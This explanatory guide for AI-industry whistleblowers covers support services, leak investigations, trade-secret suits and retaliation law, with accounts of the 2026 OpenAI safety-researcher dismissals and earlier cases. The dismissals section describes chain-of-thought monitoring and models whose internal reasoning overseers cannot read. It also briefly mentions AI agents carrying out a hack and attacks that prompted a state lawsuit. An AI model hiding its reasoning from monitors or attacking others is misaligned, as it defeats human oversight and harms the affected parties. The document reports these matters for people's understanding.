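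AIWI runs three services for people in the AI industry. Third Opinion helps insiders work out, securely and anonymously, whether they have a real concern. The Contact Hub connects them with pro bono lawyers. AIWI also lists vetted organisations that offer grants or free legal support to people who face consequences after reporting in good faith. Among older groups, Whistleblower Aid, which represented Haugen, provides free legal help in the United States, and the charity Protect runs a free advice line in the UK.

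Money for living costs is harder to find than money for lawyers. A legal defence grant won't replace a salary, and an SEC award, if one ever comes, can take years. The engineer with $2 million in units she cannot sell might need enough savings to live on for a year or more before she could afford to lose her job.

Psychological help is scarcer still. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports selected whistleblowers, offers it alongside legal advice and help with physical and online safety. Others can see their own therapist, who must keep their conversations confidential except in cases such as a serious risk of harm. They can talk about fear, isolation or a hostile workplace without describing how a model works, which avoids any dispute about trade secrets. Many employers also pay for a few counselling sessions, but someone in conflict with the company may prefer a therapist it did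 not choose. Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK, at any hour.

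## Facing an employer's leak investigation or lawsuit

An employee who talks to outsiders, even with permission, may later have to answer questions from the company's security team. By then the investigators may have read months of the employee's work messages, and the employee usually doesn't know which ones.

### How a leak investigation runs

Many leak investigations begin with a press article, and others with a tip from a colleague or an alert about a large download. Investigators first work out exactly what leaked, because a detail that appeared in only one draft narrows the search to the people who saw that draft.

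They then list everyone who had access and check the logs to see who opened, copied or forwarded the material. A log can show that an account opened a file, but not that its owner told anyone what was in it. Logs also miss people who heard the same information in a meeting.

In the interviews that follow, investigators may ask whom the employee knows outside the company and ask to see messages on a personal phone. Any company lawyer in the room represents the company, which can later decide to give the employee's answers to prosecutors. A wrong guess about a date can look like a lie, and lying to investigators is a separate ground for dismissal. It is safer to say "I don't remember" when that is true, and to ask for time to consult a lawyer. Secretly recording the interview is a bad idea in California, where recording a confidential conversation generally requires everyone's consent.

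Finally, the company decides what to do. A US employer can dismiss an at-will employee on suspicion alone, as long as the suspicion isn't a cover for an unlawful reason. It can also dismiss someone for a breach it found while looking for a different one.

Weak clues can look strong in a leak investigation. Suppose 60 people could have leaked a design and one of them did. Twelve of the 60, including the leaker, set their messages to delete automatically after a certain time. Finding that setting on someone's phone raises the chance that they are the leaker from about 2 per cent to only about 8 per cent, because 11 of the 12 people who use it are innocent.

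### What the employer may examine

| What investigators want | May they look? | What refusing can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work email, Slack, access logs, company laptop | Usually yes, without asking | Keeping a company device can lead to dismissal and a lawsuit |
| Personal phone | Only if the owner agrees or a court orders it | Often the job |
| Personal email or cloud storage | Only if the owner agrees or a court orders it, even if a work laptop has saved the password | Often the job |
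| Messages with the employee's own lawyer | No, unless the employee gives up the privilege | Possibly the job, but showing them may give up the privilege |

Federal privacy law lets employers read messages on systems they provide, and most employers have staff agree to monitoring when they join. The constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, not to private companies. Dismissed employees also lose their unvested equity, so an employee who is fired for refusing a phone search can lose several hundred thousand dollars, which makes consent to the search less than fully voluntary.

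Section 980 of California's Labor Code restricts employers' requests for personal "social media", which it defines broadly enough to include text and instant messages. An employer may ask an employee to share messages it reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. But the section forbids asking employees to open personal accounts in the employer's presence, and the exception for investigations does not clearly cover this. An employee could therefore offer copies of one conversation but decline to unlock their phone while an investigator watches. The employer cannot lawfully punish someone for refusing a request that violates the section, though it may still dismiss them for other lawful reasons.

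An employee who hands over an unlocked phone can also expose a report they made to a regulator, or a colleague who has nothing to do with the leak. A lawyer can propose that a neutral examiner search the phone only for messages with one person between two dates.

Deleting messages after an investigation has begun is legally risky. If the employee expects a lawsuit, a court may punish them for destroying evidence, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Someone who already uses disappearing messages should ask a lawyer whether to switch them off.

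### How closely AI companies watch their staff

Public evidence on monitoring comes mostly from press reports about particular companies. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI was protecting its secrets with fingerprint scans at some rooms and with "information tenting", which limits knowledge of a sensitive project to approved staff. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told the staff who train its Grok model to install Hubstaff, a program that can record which websites and applications a person uses, and that some had to install it on their own computers. xAI said the software was for managing work, but its records could also help the company trace a leak.

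Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information and expected to dismiss more. Large developers have given few such figures. This one doesn't show how many people Meta investigated or cleared, or whether any of the 20 had reported a danger.

### Balesni, Korbak and Wang before the investigation

The best-documented leak investigation at a frontier developer ended with OpenAI dismissing three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

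All three had worked on keeping models' written reasoning readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read those steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on preserving this ability, and Wang was a co-author. They warned that developers might build models that do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

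In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs of that kind. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. According to the Journal's account in the Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

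Balesni and Korbak also helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. OpenAI's vice president for research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

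Wang had returned to OpenAI in 2025 after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. She co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni credit Wang with coining "pacing", the term behind the summer letter that called for slower AI development. They count 394 OpenAI employees among the summer letter's signatories.

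### From the Astra article to the dismissals

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak.

The three were plausible people to question. They had campaigned on this subject, and Korbak had worked on why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. His work gave him relevant knowledge, but everyone else working on the problem had such knowledge too.

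In September OpenAI's security investigators called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal conversations with him. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for those chats. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information.

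About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October, the day the news broke. OpenAI said that day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

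Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR but did not tell him which statements it meant or when he had made them, and gave him nothing in writing.

The three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They denied being The Information's source and wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also reports their claim that they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and tell staff clearly how they may work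 with safety organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI agrees with the researchers about preserving monitorability and says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. According to KJZZ, OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

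OpenAI has been more specific about Signal. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved its use, but that using it wasn't the sole reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Both could be right, because a common practice can still break a company's rules.

### Wang's email access

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to the inbox for work, and nearly a year before her dismissal she asked the company to remove her access, but it didn't. She says that in September she mistakenly opened a sensitive email addressed to the executive, reported this immediately and shared the contents with nobody.

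OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says the company gave her. OpenAI may object to how often she opened messages or what she did with them, or Wang may have misunderstood or misreported what the company told her. Or the company may have given her a reason it now finds hard to defend.

Her request to remove the access should have left a record, and the mail system should show which messages she opened. Opening one email and promptly reporting it would fit her account, but opening dozens over several months would not.

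### What would settle the dispute

| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did any of them inform The Information? | It began investigating after the article but has not publicly named them as the source | All three deny it | Contacts with the reporters; who knew each detail in the article |
| Did they give outside researchers company secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information, which it has not described | They never shared confidential information outside the company | The documents they sent; OpenAI's written permission; its agreement with METR |
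| Did using Signal break a rule? | OpenAI had not approved it | It was normal practice | The policy in force at the time; whether managers also used Signal for work |
| Was there a further breach? | Yes, beyond what the letter describes | OpenAI never explained one in writing | The investigators' report, with dates and the rules broken |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Loss of trust | Balesni believes they put safety ahead of the company's interests | Messages among the people who decided; how OpenAI treated others who broke the same rules |

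Neither side has published enough of this evidence to prove its account. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold its report, which could describe the secrets it wants to protect or name colleagues who gave evidence. It could still say which policy each person broke and whether they shared anything with an outsider. The researchers could publish the written authorisation to speak to Greenblatt, if they have it and their confidentiality agreements allow it.

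Both accounts are harder to check because the messages that could have shown whether the researchers leaked anything may no longer exist. Signal deletes disappearing messages from both phones when the timer runs out.

The researchers' outspokenness is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. The company had tolerated Korbak's criticism. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. It also did not dismiss the other 391 employees who, by the letter's count, signed the call for pacing. But few of those employees were also working closely with METR and Greenblatt, so their treatment is weak evidence of whether OpenAI punished the three researchers for that work.

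The law may not protect the researchers even if their account is right. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups. He thinks there probably shouldn't be one, and he reserves judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers. Their best legal argument would therefore rest on what they told OpenAI's managers and directors. They would have to show that those warnings met a statute's conditions for protection and led to the dismissals.

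As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit by any of the three researchers, a settlement with OpenAI or an official finding about the dismissals. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence. They set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The letter can't compel an answer, but a House committee could issue a subpoena after Democrats take control of the chamber in January.

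California's lawsuit is about the agents' attacks, but it might produce records relevant to the dismissals. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. If the court orders fuller disclosure, internal messages about METR's investigation could show how managers regarded Korbak's work. A ruling against OpenAI would not settle whether it had good reason to fire him.

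### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed better protection against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared it with board members. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that the personnel department officially warned him for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. In interviews before his dismissal, OpenAI also asked him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

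The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He says he had checked it for sensitive material and that such sharing was normal at the time. He says that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by 2027 or 2028. He also says the company faulted him for being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who he had sent it to.

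OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Aschenbrenner says the company told him it fired him, rather than just warning him again, because of the memo. The public evidence for this is his own account, and a written record confirming it would contradict OpenAI's public statement.

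In both cases, a safety researcher had shared a document with outside experts, said he had removed secrets from it or checked it for them, and lost his job for mishandling information. Aschenbrenner could identify the document and argue about whether it was harmless, but Balesni and Korbak say they still don't know what they are supposed to have revealed. The similarities make it reasonable to ask whether OpenAI punishes contact with outside safety researchers, but two disputed cases in more than two years, at a company with thousands of staff, can't establish a practice.

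### Are colleagues afraid to speak?

The three researchers say their dismissals frightened colleagues who had talked openly with outside experts. Former OpenAI employees made similar comments. One, Pamela Mishkin, told staff at every AI company that they could lose their jobs at any moment, according to Mowshowitz. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang says she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on.

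The claim is plausible because people who saw OpenAI fire the colleague it had assigned to work with METR have reason to be careful with METR, especially if they don't know what he did wrong. But the public evidence is thin, consisting mainly of secondhand reports and predictions from people who were in dispute with OpenAI or had already left. Mowshowitz noted that current OpenAI staff had not commented. They may have been afraid, or they may have thought the dismissals were justified and preferred not to criticise former colleagues in public.

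Better evidence would be the number of concerns staff raised, through the hotline and with outside evaluators, before and after 1 October, although OpenAI's November change to its rules for evaluators would complicate the comparison. An anonymous survey would need a similar one from before the dismissals to compare against. Any company wants some caution after a real leak, but caution does harm when staff who can't tell what the rules forbid stop having conversations that the rules allow.

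### Trade-secret suits against departing staff

A company can also sue an employee, even after firing them. The main federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets a company seek damages, the return of its files and a court order against using them. The company must show that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the person acquired, disclosed or used it improperly.

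In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that, after selling about $7 million of company stock, he copied confidential files about Grok to a personal device and tried to hide it. xAI also said that he admitted to its representatives in meetings that he had taken files. In early September Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted a temporary restraining order. It required Li to surrender devices and account access, and kept him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI checked that he no longer had its files. Such an order preserves the situation while a case begins, without deciding whether the person stole anything.

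xAI then sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired Li and others to obtain xAI's secrets. In February 2026 the same judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had not described misconduct by OpenAI itself, such as telling the engineers to take files or using what they took. She allowed xAI to file an amended version. Her ruling separates two claims that companies often run together: that a departing employee copied files, and that the new employer stole them.

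Other AI companies have brought similar suits. In September 2025 Scale AI, which supplies training data, sued its rival Mercor and its own former employee Eugene Ling, accusing him of taking more than 100 confidential documents. Ling said publicly that he still had files in a personal drive but had not used them. In October 2025 the data-analysis company Palantir sued former engineers in New York after they joined Percepta, an AI start-up. Palantir relied partly on contract terms that restricted the engineers from working for competitors, so a suit like this can succeed in part even if nobody copied a file. California would not enforce those terms.

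All these disputes concern people who went to work for competitors, so they do not show how a court would treat an employee who took documents to report a danger. The Act's immunity might cover that person if they gave the documents only to an official or a lawyer. If they kept a copy for a future book, they would be much closer to Li's position.

In a well-founded suit, the company usually identifies particular files, shows when the person copied them and asks for their return. It may have asked for them back before suing. When a suit is meant mainly to deter, the company tends to be vague about the secret and to make broad demands, such as for every message the person has exchanged with journalists or former colleagues. A complaint filed two days after a large download suggests concern about the files. If the company instead sued a year later, just after the person criticised it on television,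 that suggests another motive. But a company with a strong claim may also hope that the case frightens others, so motive alone does not make a suit baseless.

Defending against even a weak claim can be expensive. California's trade-secret law requires a company to describe the secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand related evidence from the defendant. In August 2025, in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has no such requirement. A company that sues under the federal law may therefore get access to a former employee's messages before it has said exactly what it accuses them of taking, unless the judge orders otherwise.

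Under the Act, a court may not bar someone from taking a new job. It may put conditions on the job, but only based on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. If the company sued in bad faith and the defendant wins, the court can make the company pay the defendant's legal fees at the end of the case. Until then, the former employee has to pay a lawyer or find one who will wait for payment.

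People who leave an AI developer are safest if they take no files and return the company's devices before their last day. Someone who later finds a forgotten folder of company files in a personal cloud account should call a lawyer before deleting it. The company's logs may still show that the files were copied, and deleting them can then look like an attempt to hide the copying.

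## Proving retaliation and obtaining a remedy

An employee who loses their job after making a protected disclosure still has to prove that the two are connected. The company will give its own reason for the job loss, and it holds most of the documents that could show whether that reason is the real one.

The case that shapes this area of US law comes from banking. Trevor Murray wrote research reports on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS, and US rules required him to certify that they reflected his own views. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), he told his supervisor in December 2011 and January 2012 that traders were pressing him to skew his reports, and said this pressure was unethical and illegal. The supervisor later told him to write what the business line wanted, and recommended removing him from the headcount. UBS fired Murray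 in February 2012, and the dispute lasted until 2026.

### What the employee has to show

Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The judge told the jury that he had to show four things to be more likely than not:

1. He made a report that the Act protects.
2. UBS knew about the report.
3. UBS took an adverse action against him.
4. The report was a contributing factor in that action.

Most US retaliation laws use a similar list and differ mainly over the causal link.

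Adverse actions include dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats and harassment. The proposed U.S. AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would also forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so a former employee could argue that it covers exclusion from a share sale.

If an employee reported anonymously, it can be hard to prove that the company knew who sent the report, because the employee needs evidence that the company worked it out. In *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise advises investigators who know a whistleblower's name not to share it, partly to limit the risk of retaliation. If they follow that advice, a manager who later dismisses the whistleblower may truthfully say that he did not know who made the report.

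The jurors in Murray's case asked whether to consider the knowledge and influence of only the person with the final say, or of everyone who contributed to the decision. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of the report had affected the decision because of it. Under that instruction, a worker can still prove retaliation when the chief executive didn't know of the report, if a manager who did know recommended the dismissal because of it.

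### How much the report must have mattered

Under a "but for" standard, employees must prove that they would have kept their jobs if they had not made the report. US courts apply this standard to retaliation claims under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

Under the "contributing factor" standard, the employee must prove that the report helped to bring about the dismissal, even if other reasons mattered more. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Congress first wrote this rule for federal employees in 1989. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Murray's lawyers (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, 2025) count at least a dozen statutes that now use it.

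Suppose jurors are sure that a report played some part in a dismissal, but think it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. Under the "but for" standard the employee loses, because there is only a 40 per cent chance that the employee would have kept the job without the report. Under the contributing-factor standard the employee probably wins, because the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Courts put no exact percentage on "clear and convincing", but it means a good deal more than 60.

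Murray's jury found for him in 2017. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, threw out the verdict because the judge had not required proof of "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that Murray didn't have to show hostility. An employer that moves a whistleblower because of his report breaks the law even if it sincerely believes he would be happier elsewhere. Justice Alito added in a concurring opinion that the employee must still show that the report was one of the employer's reasons.

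UBS had objected that this would punish innocent employers. It gave the example of an employee left with no work because a client leaves over the employee's whistleblowing. The Court answered that the employer would win if it could prove that it would still have cut the job if the client had left for some other reason.

In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit then threw out the verdict again, by two votes to one. The trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority thought this too broad, because a company might consult a lawyer before dismissing a whistleblower, which affects how the dismissal happens without making it more likely.

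Anand and colleagues replied that eight other federal appeals courts use the definition the majority rejected. They also wrote that the jury had "expressly found" that UBS would not have fired Murray but for his whistleblowing. That overstates the verdict, since the jury found only that UBS had failed to prove it would have fired him anyway. *Brief in Opposition* (Scalia, Hungar and colleagues, 2025), filed by UBS's lawyers, relied on the Supreme Court's own description of a contributing factor as having "a share in bringing about" the result. In November 2025, the Court declined to hear the case a second time (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). A Sarbanes-Oxley claim is therefore still slightly easier for an employee to prove in San Francisco, where the broader definition applies, than in New York.

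### California, the European Union and S. 1792

California's rule for section 1102.5 claims closely resembles the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the state's supreme court confirmed that employees do not have to prove the employer's stated reason false. SB 53 divides the burden of proof in the same way. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which Debevoise lists among the laws available to people dismissed after raising AI risks, adds a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the protected conduct.

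The EU's Whistleblower Directive places the lightest burden of proof on the employee, who has to show only that they made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds" for its action.

| Rule | The employee proves | The employer must then prove |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Without the complaint, the employer would not have acted | Nothing, though it must state a lawful reason |
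| Sarbanes-Oxley | The report contributed to the action | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway |
| California section 1102.5 and SB 53 | The report contributed to the action | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons |
| EU Directive | A protected report and later harm | Duly justified grounds for the action |
| S. 1792 (not law) | In a Labor Department complaint, that the report contributed | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway |

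S. 1792 applies the contributing-factor rule to complaints filed with the Labor Department but doesn't mention burdens of proof for lawsuits. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies the rule to lawsuits too. A judge would probably do the same under S. 1792, but a developer could argue that the employee must prove "but-for" causation instead. Congress could prevent that argument by adding one sentence to the bill.

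### Evidence of pretext

Few employers write down that they are dismissing someone for making a report, so employees usually rely on circumstantial evidence. Some kinds of circumstantial evidence are much stronger than others.

Timing is the easiest evidence to show. UBS fired Murray about a month after his second report, and a month or two after his supervisor gave him a very strong performance review. Under the 1989 law on federal employees, knowledge of a report and a dismissal soon afterwards can be enough to show that the report was a contributing factor. But a written warning that predates the report weakens the inference considerably, because it suggests the company was already unhappy with the employee.

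If an employer changes its explanation for a dismissal, that is often better evidence of retaliation than the timing. When a company first blames a reorganisation, then poor performance, then a breach of security, a jury may conclude that it was looking for a reason. An explanation that fits the facts badly can also be evidence. UBS blamed Murray's dismissal on market difficulties and a $2 billion loss at a trading desk in London. Yet his supervisor had suggested moving him to a job in which he would no longer have to certify his independence, so a jury could reasonably ask whether UBS dismissed him to save money or because he was independent.

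Proving unequal treatment requires a comparison with someone who did the same thing but had not made a report. If five engineers sent work files to personal accounts and the company dismissed only the one who had written to a regulator, the company needs to explain why. The dismissed engineer rarely knows about the other four before getting access to the company's records through a lawsuit.

US employers generally don't have to explain a dismissal in writing, so Korbak's complaint that OpenAI gave him no written explanation is weak evidence of retaliation by itself. A written explanation that the company produced only after receiving a lawyer's letter is more suspicious. In California, a dismissed employee can request their personnel file, which the employer generally has to provide within 30 days.

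### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had spoken out against "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT that Altman announced in October 2025, according to TechSpot. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, which OpenAI gave as its reason for firing her. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

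Nobody disputes the dismissal, and OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing her views if she gave them to the executives who dismissed her. Her first difficulty would be showing that she made a protected disclosure, because opposing a launch as unwise is not reporting a violation. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised child-safety concerns. Section 1102.5 could cover those if she had reasonable cause to believe that the product would break a law, such as one on showing sexual material to minors. SB 53 would probably not help, since it had only just taken effect and her objections did not concern a catastrophic risk. Her claim would therefore depend heavily on how she worded her emails.

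If her objections were legally protected, the timing would favour her, because OpenAI fired her within weeks. OpenAI would point to the colleague's complaint. The test from *Murray* would be whether OpenAI would have fired a vice president who faced the same complaint but had supported adult mode.

It would help OpenAI if the complaint against her came before she objected to the product, or if investigators heard her witnesses and the company had dismissed others in similar cases. It would help her if the complaint came after her objections, or if other executives had kept their jobs after similar findings. Even a true accusation would not decide the case if OpenAI normally gave a warning for such conduct.

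Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one can prove that her firing was retaliation, and on the public evidence they are right. But if she could show that her objections were protected and contributed to the firing, OpenAI would bear the heavier burden of proof, and she would not have to prove that it acted out of spite.

### Timnit Gebru

When Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020, the two sides disagreed about whether she had been dismissed. Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a leaving date. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately,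 but she says it fired her.

Timnit Gebru's conditional offer to leave Google later was not clearly an immediate resignation, so she would have had a reasonable argument that Google took an adverse action against her. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" would have been a poor basis for a whistleblower claim, because it warned of risks in a technology and did not report a breach of law.

She had a better argument based on an email she sent to an internal group for women and their allies shortly before she left. In it she criticised Google's record on hiring and treating under-represented staff and urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing. Federal and California law protect employees who oppose discrimination at work. When Google accepted her resignation, it cited the email as inconsistent with what it expected of a manager, so she would not have had to infer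 that the email played a part. Google could have answered that it objected to a manager telling staff to stop their work, not to her complaint about discrimination.

There was also some evidence of unequal treatment. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that she had submitted the paper too late for proper review and that it ignored relevant research. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. His experience alone does not establish the company's practice, but it would have justified demanding the review records of other papers. No court has ruled on either account.

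### Deadlines, agencies and arbitration

A strong claim can fail because the employee filed it late or in the wrong place.

| Law | Where the claim starts | Deadline | Can a contract force it into arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Labor Department | 180 days | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Federal court | Six years, or three after learning the key facts; ten at most | Usually yes |
| California section 1102.5 | Court or state Labor Commissioner | Generally three years in court, one year with the Commissioner | Usually yes |
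| New York section 740 | Court | Two years | Usually yes |
| S. 1792 (not law) | Labor Department | Apparently 90 days | No |

The bill S. 1792 would allow six years for a lawsuit, but an employee could sue only after filing a Labor Department complaint and waiting 180 days without a final decision. Those complaints would follow the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law, which, as Wilson and colleagues note, gives people 90 days to file. Unless Congress adds a longer deadline, an employee who spends four months finding a lawyer could lose the right to sue.

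The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates these complaints, often slowly. Wilson and colleagues report that OSHA spent nearly four years on the complaint of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, and that three more years passed before he gave evidence. He died by suicide during the days when he was being questioned. After 180 days, an employee can stop waiting for OSHA and go to court, as Murray did, but courts have long backlogs too.

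Arbitration is usually faster than going to court, but it has no jury, is generally private and allows only very limited appeals. Alexander Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) examined cases from one large arbitration provider between 2003 and 2007. Cases that reached a decision took about a year on average, and employees won something in 21 per cent of 1,213 decisions. The median winning award was $36,500. These were ordinary employment disputes, and weaker cases may be more likely to end up in arbitration, so the figures do not show how a safety researcher would fare.

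States have little power to forbid compulsory arbitration because federal law overrides theirs, and a federal appeals court blocked California's attempt in 2023. Google stopped requiring its own employees to arbitrate in 2019, after a staff walkout. Employees at other companies have to check their hiring papers to find out whether they agreed to arbitration.

### What a successful employee receives

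Sarbanes-Oxley provides for reinstatement, back pay and compensation for other losses. The jury awarded Murray $903,300. According to the law firm Miller Nash, $653,300 of that was back pay and $250,000 was for non-economic harm. The judge added $1.77 million for legal fees and costs, almost twice the damages.

An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2025, so UBS no longer had to pay any of it (Insurance Journal, *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win*, 2025). In February 2026 a judge ordered a full retrial (Jarvis, *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case*, 2026). The two sides settled in principle in March, about 14 years after UBS fired Murray (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026). Most cases end much sooner, but an employer with money can keep appealing for years, as UBS did.

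Reinstatement is most useful if the employee returns quickly. A researcher who returns after four years to colleagues who gave evidence against her and projects she is not cleared to discuss may have little to do. Courts can award future pay instead when reinstatement would not work.

S. 1792 would add twice the employee's back pay, with interest, and legal fees. The bill doesn't define back pay, and whether the term includes equity that would have vested matters greatly for AI staff. An employee could also claim the equity as compensatory damages or under the bill's catch-all for "any other appropriate remedy", but would not necessarily get double its value.

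### How often claims succeed, and how often people suffer

Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) studied more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6 per cent of the cases that OSHA decided and 6.5 per cent of those that went on to administrative judges. Many lost on legal points, such as missing the filing deadline or working for an employer the Act didn't cover. Congress has since doubled the time allowed for filing and extended the Act to more subsidiaries, so the rates may be higher now.

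These figures also leave out settlements. In *Individual Justice or Collective Legal Mobilization?* (2010), Nielsen, Nelson and Lancaster followed about 1,700 federal job-discrimination suits filed between 1988 and 2003. Plaintiffs won at trial in only 2 per cent of them, but 58 per cent settled. Discrimination suits are not whistleblower claims, and a settlement may be small, but it would be a mistake to read Moberly's 3.6 per cent as the share of whistleblowers who received any money.

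Survey estimates of retaliation vary widely. In a 2013 Ethics Resource Center survey of thousands of US workers, 21 per cent of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. The organisation's later surveys, under the name Ethics & Compliance Initiative, put the US figure at 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020.

Changes in the survey probably explain part of the almost fourfold rise over seven years, since employers are unlikely to have become that much more vindictive. The figures also count whatever respondents regarded as retaliation, which can include being left out of meetings, so they cannot be compared directly with dismissals. Neither these surveys nor Beri and Baker's sample of well-known whistleblowers measures the risk for staff at frontier developers.

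### What a claim might be worth

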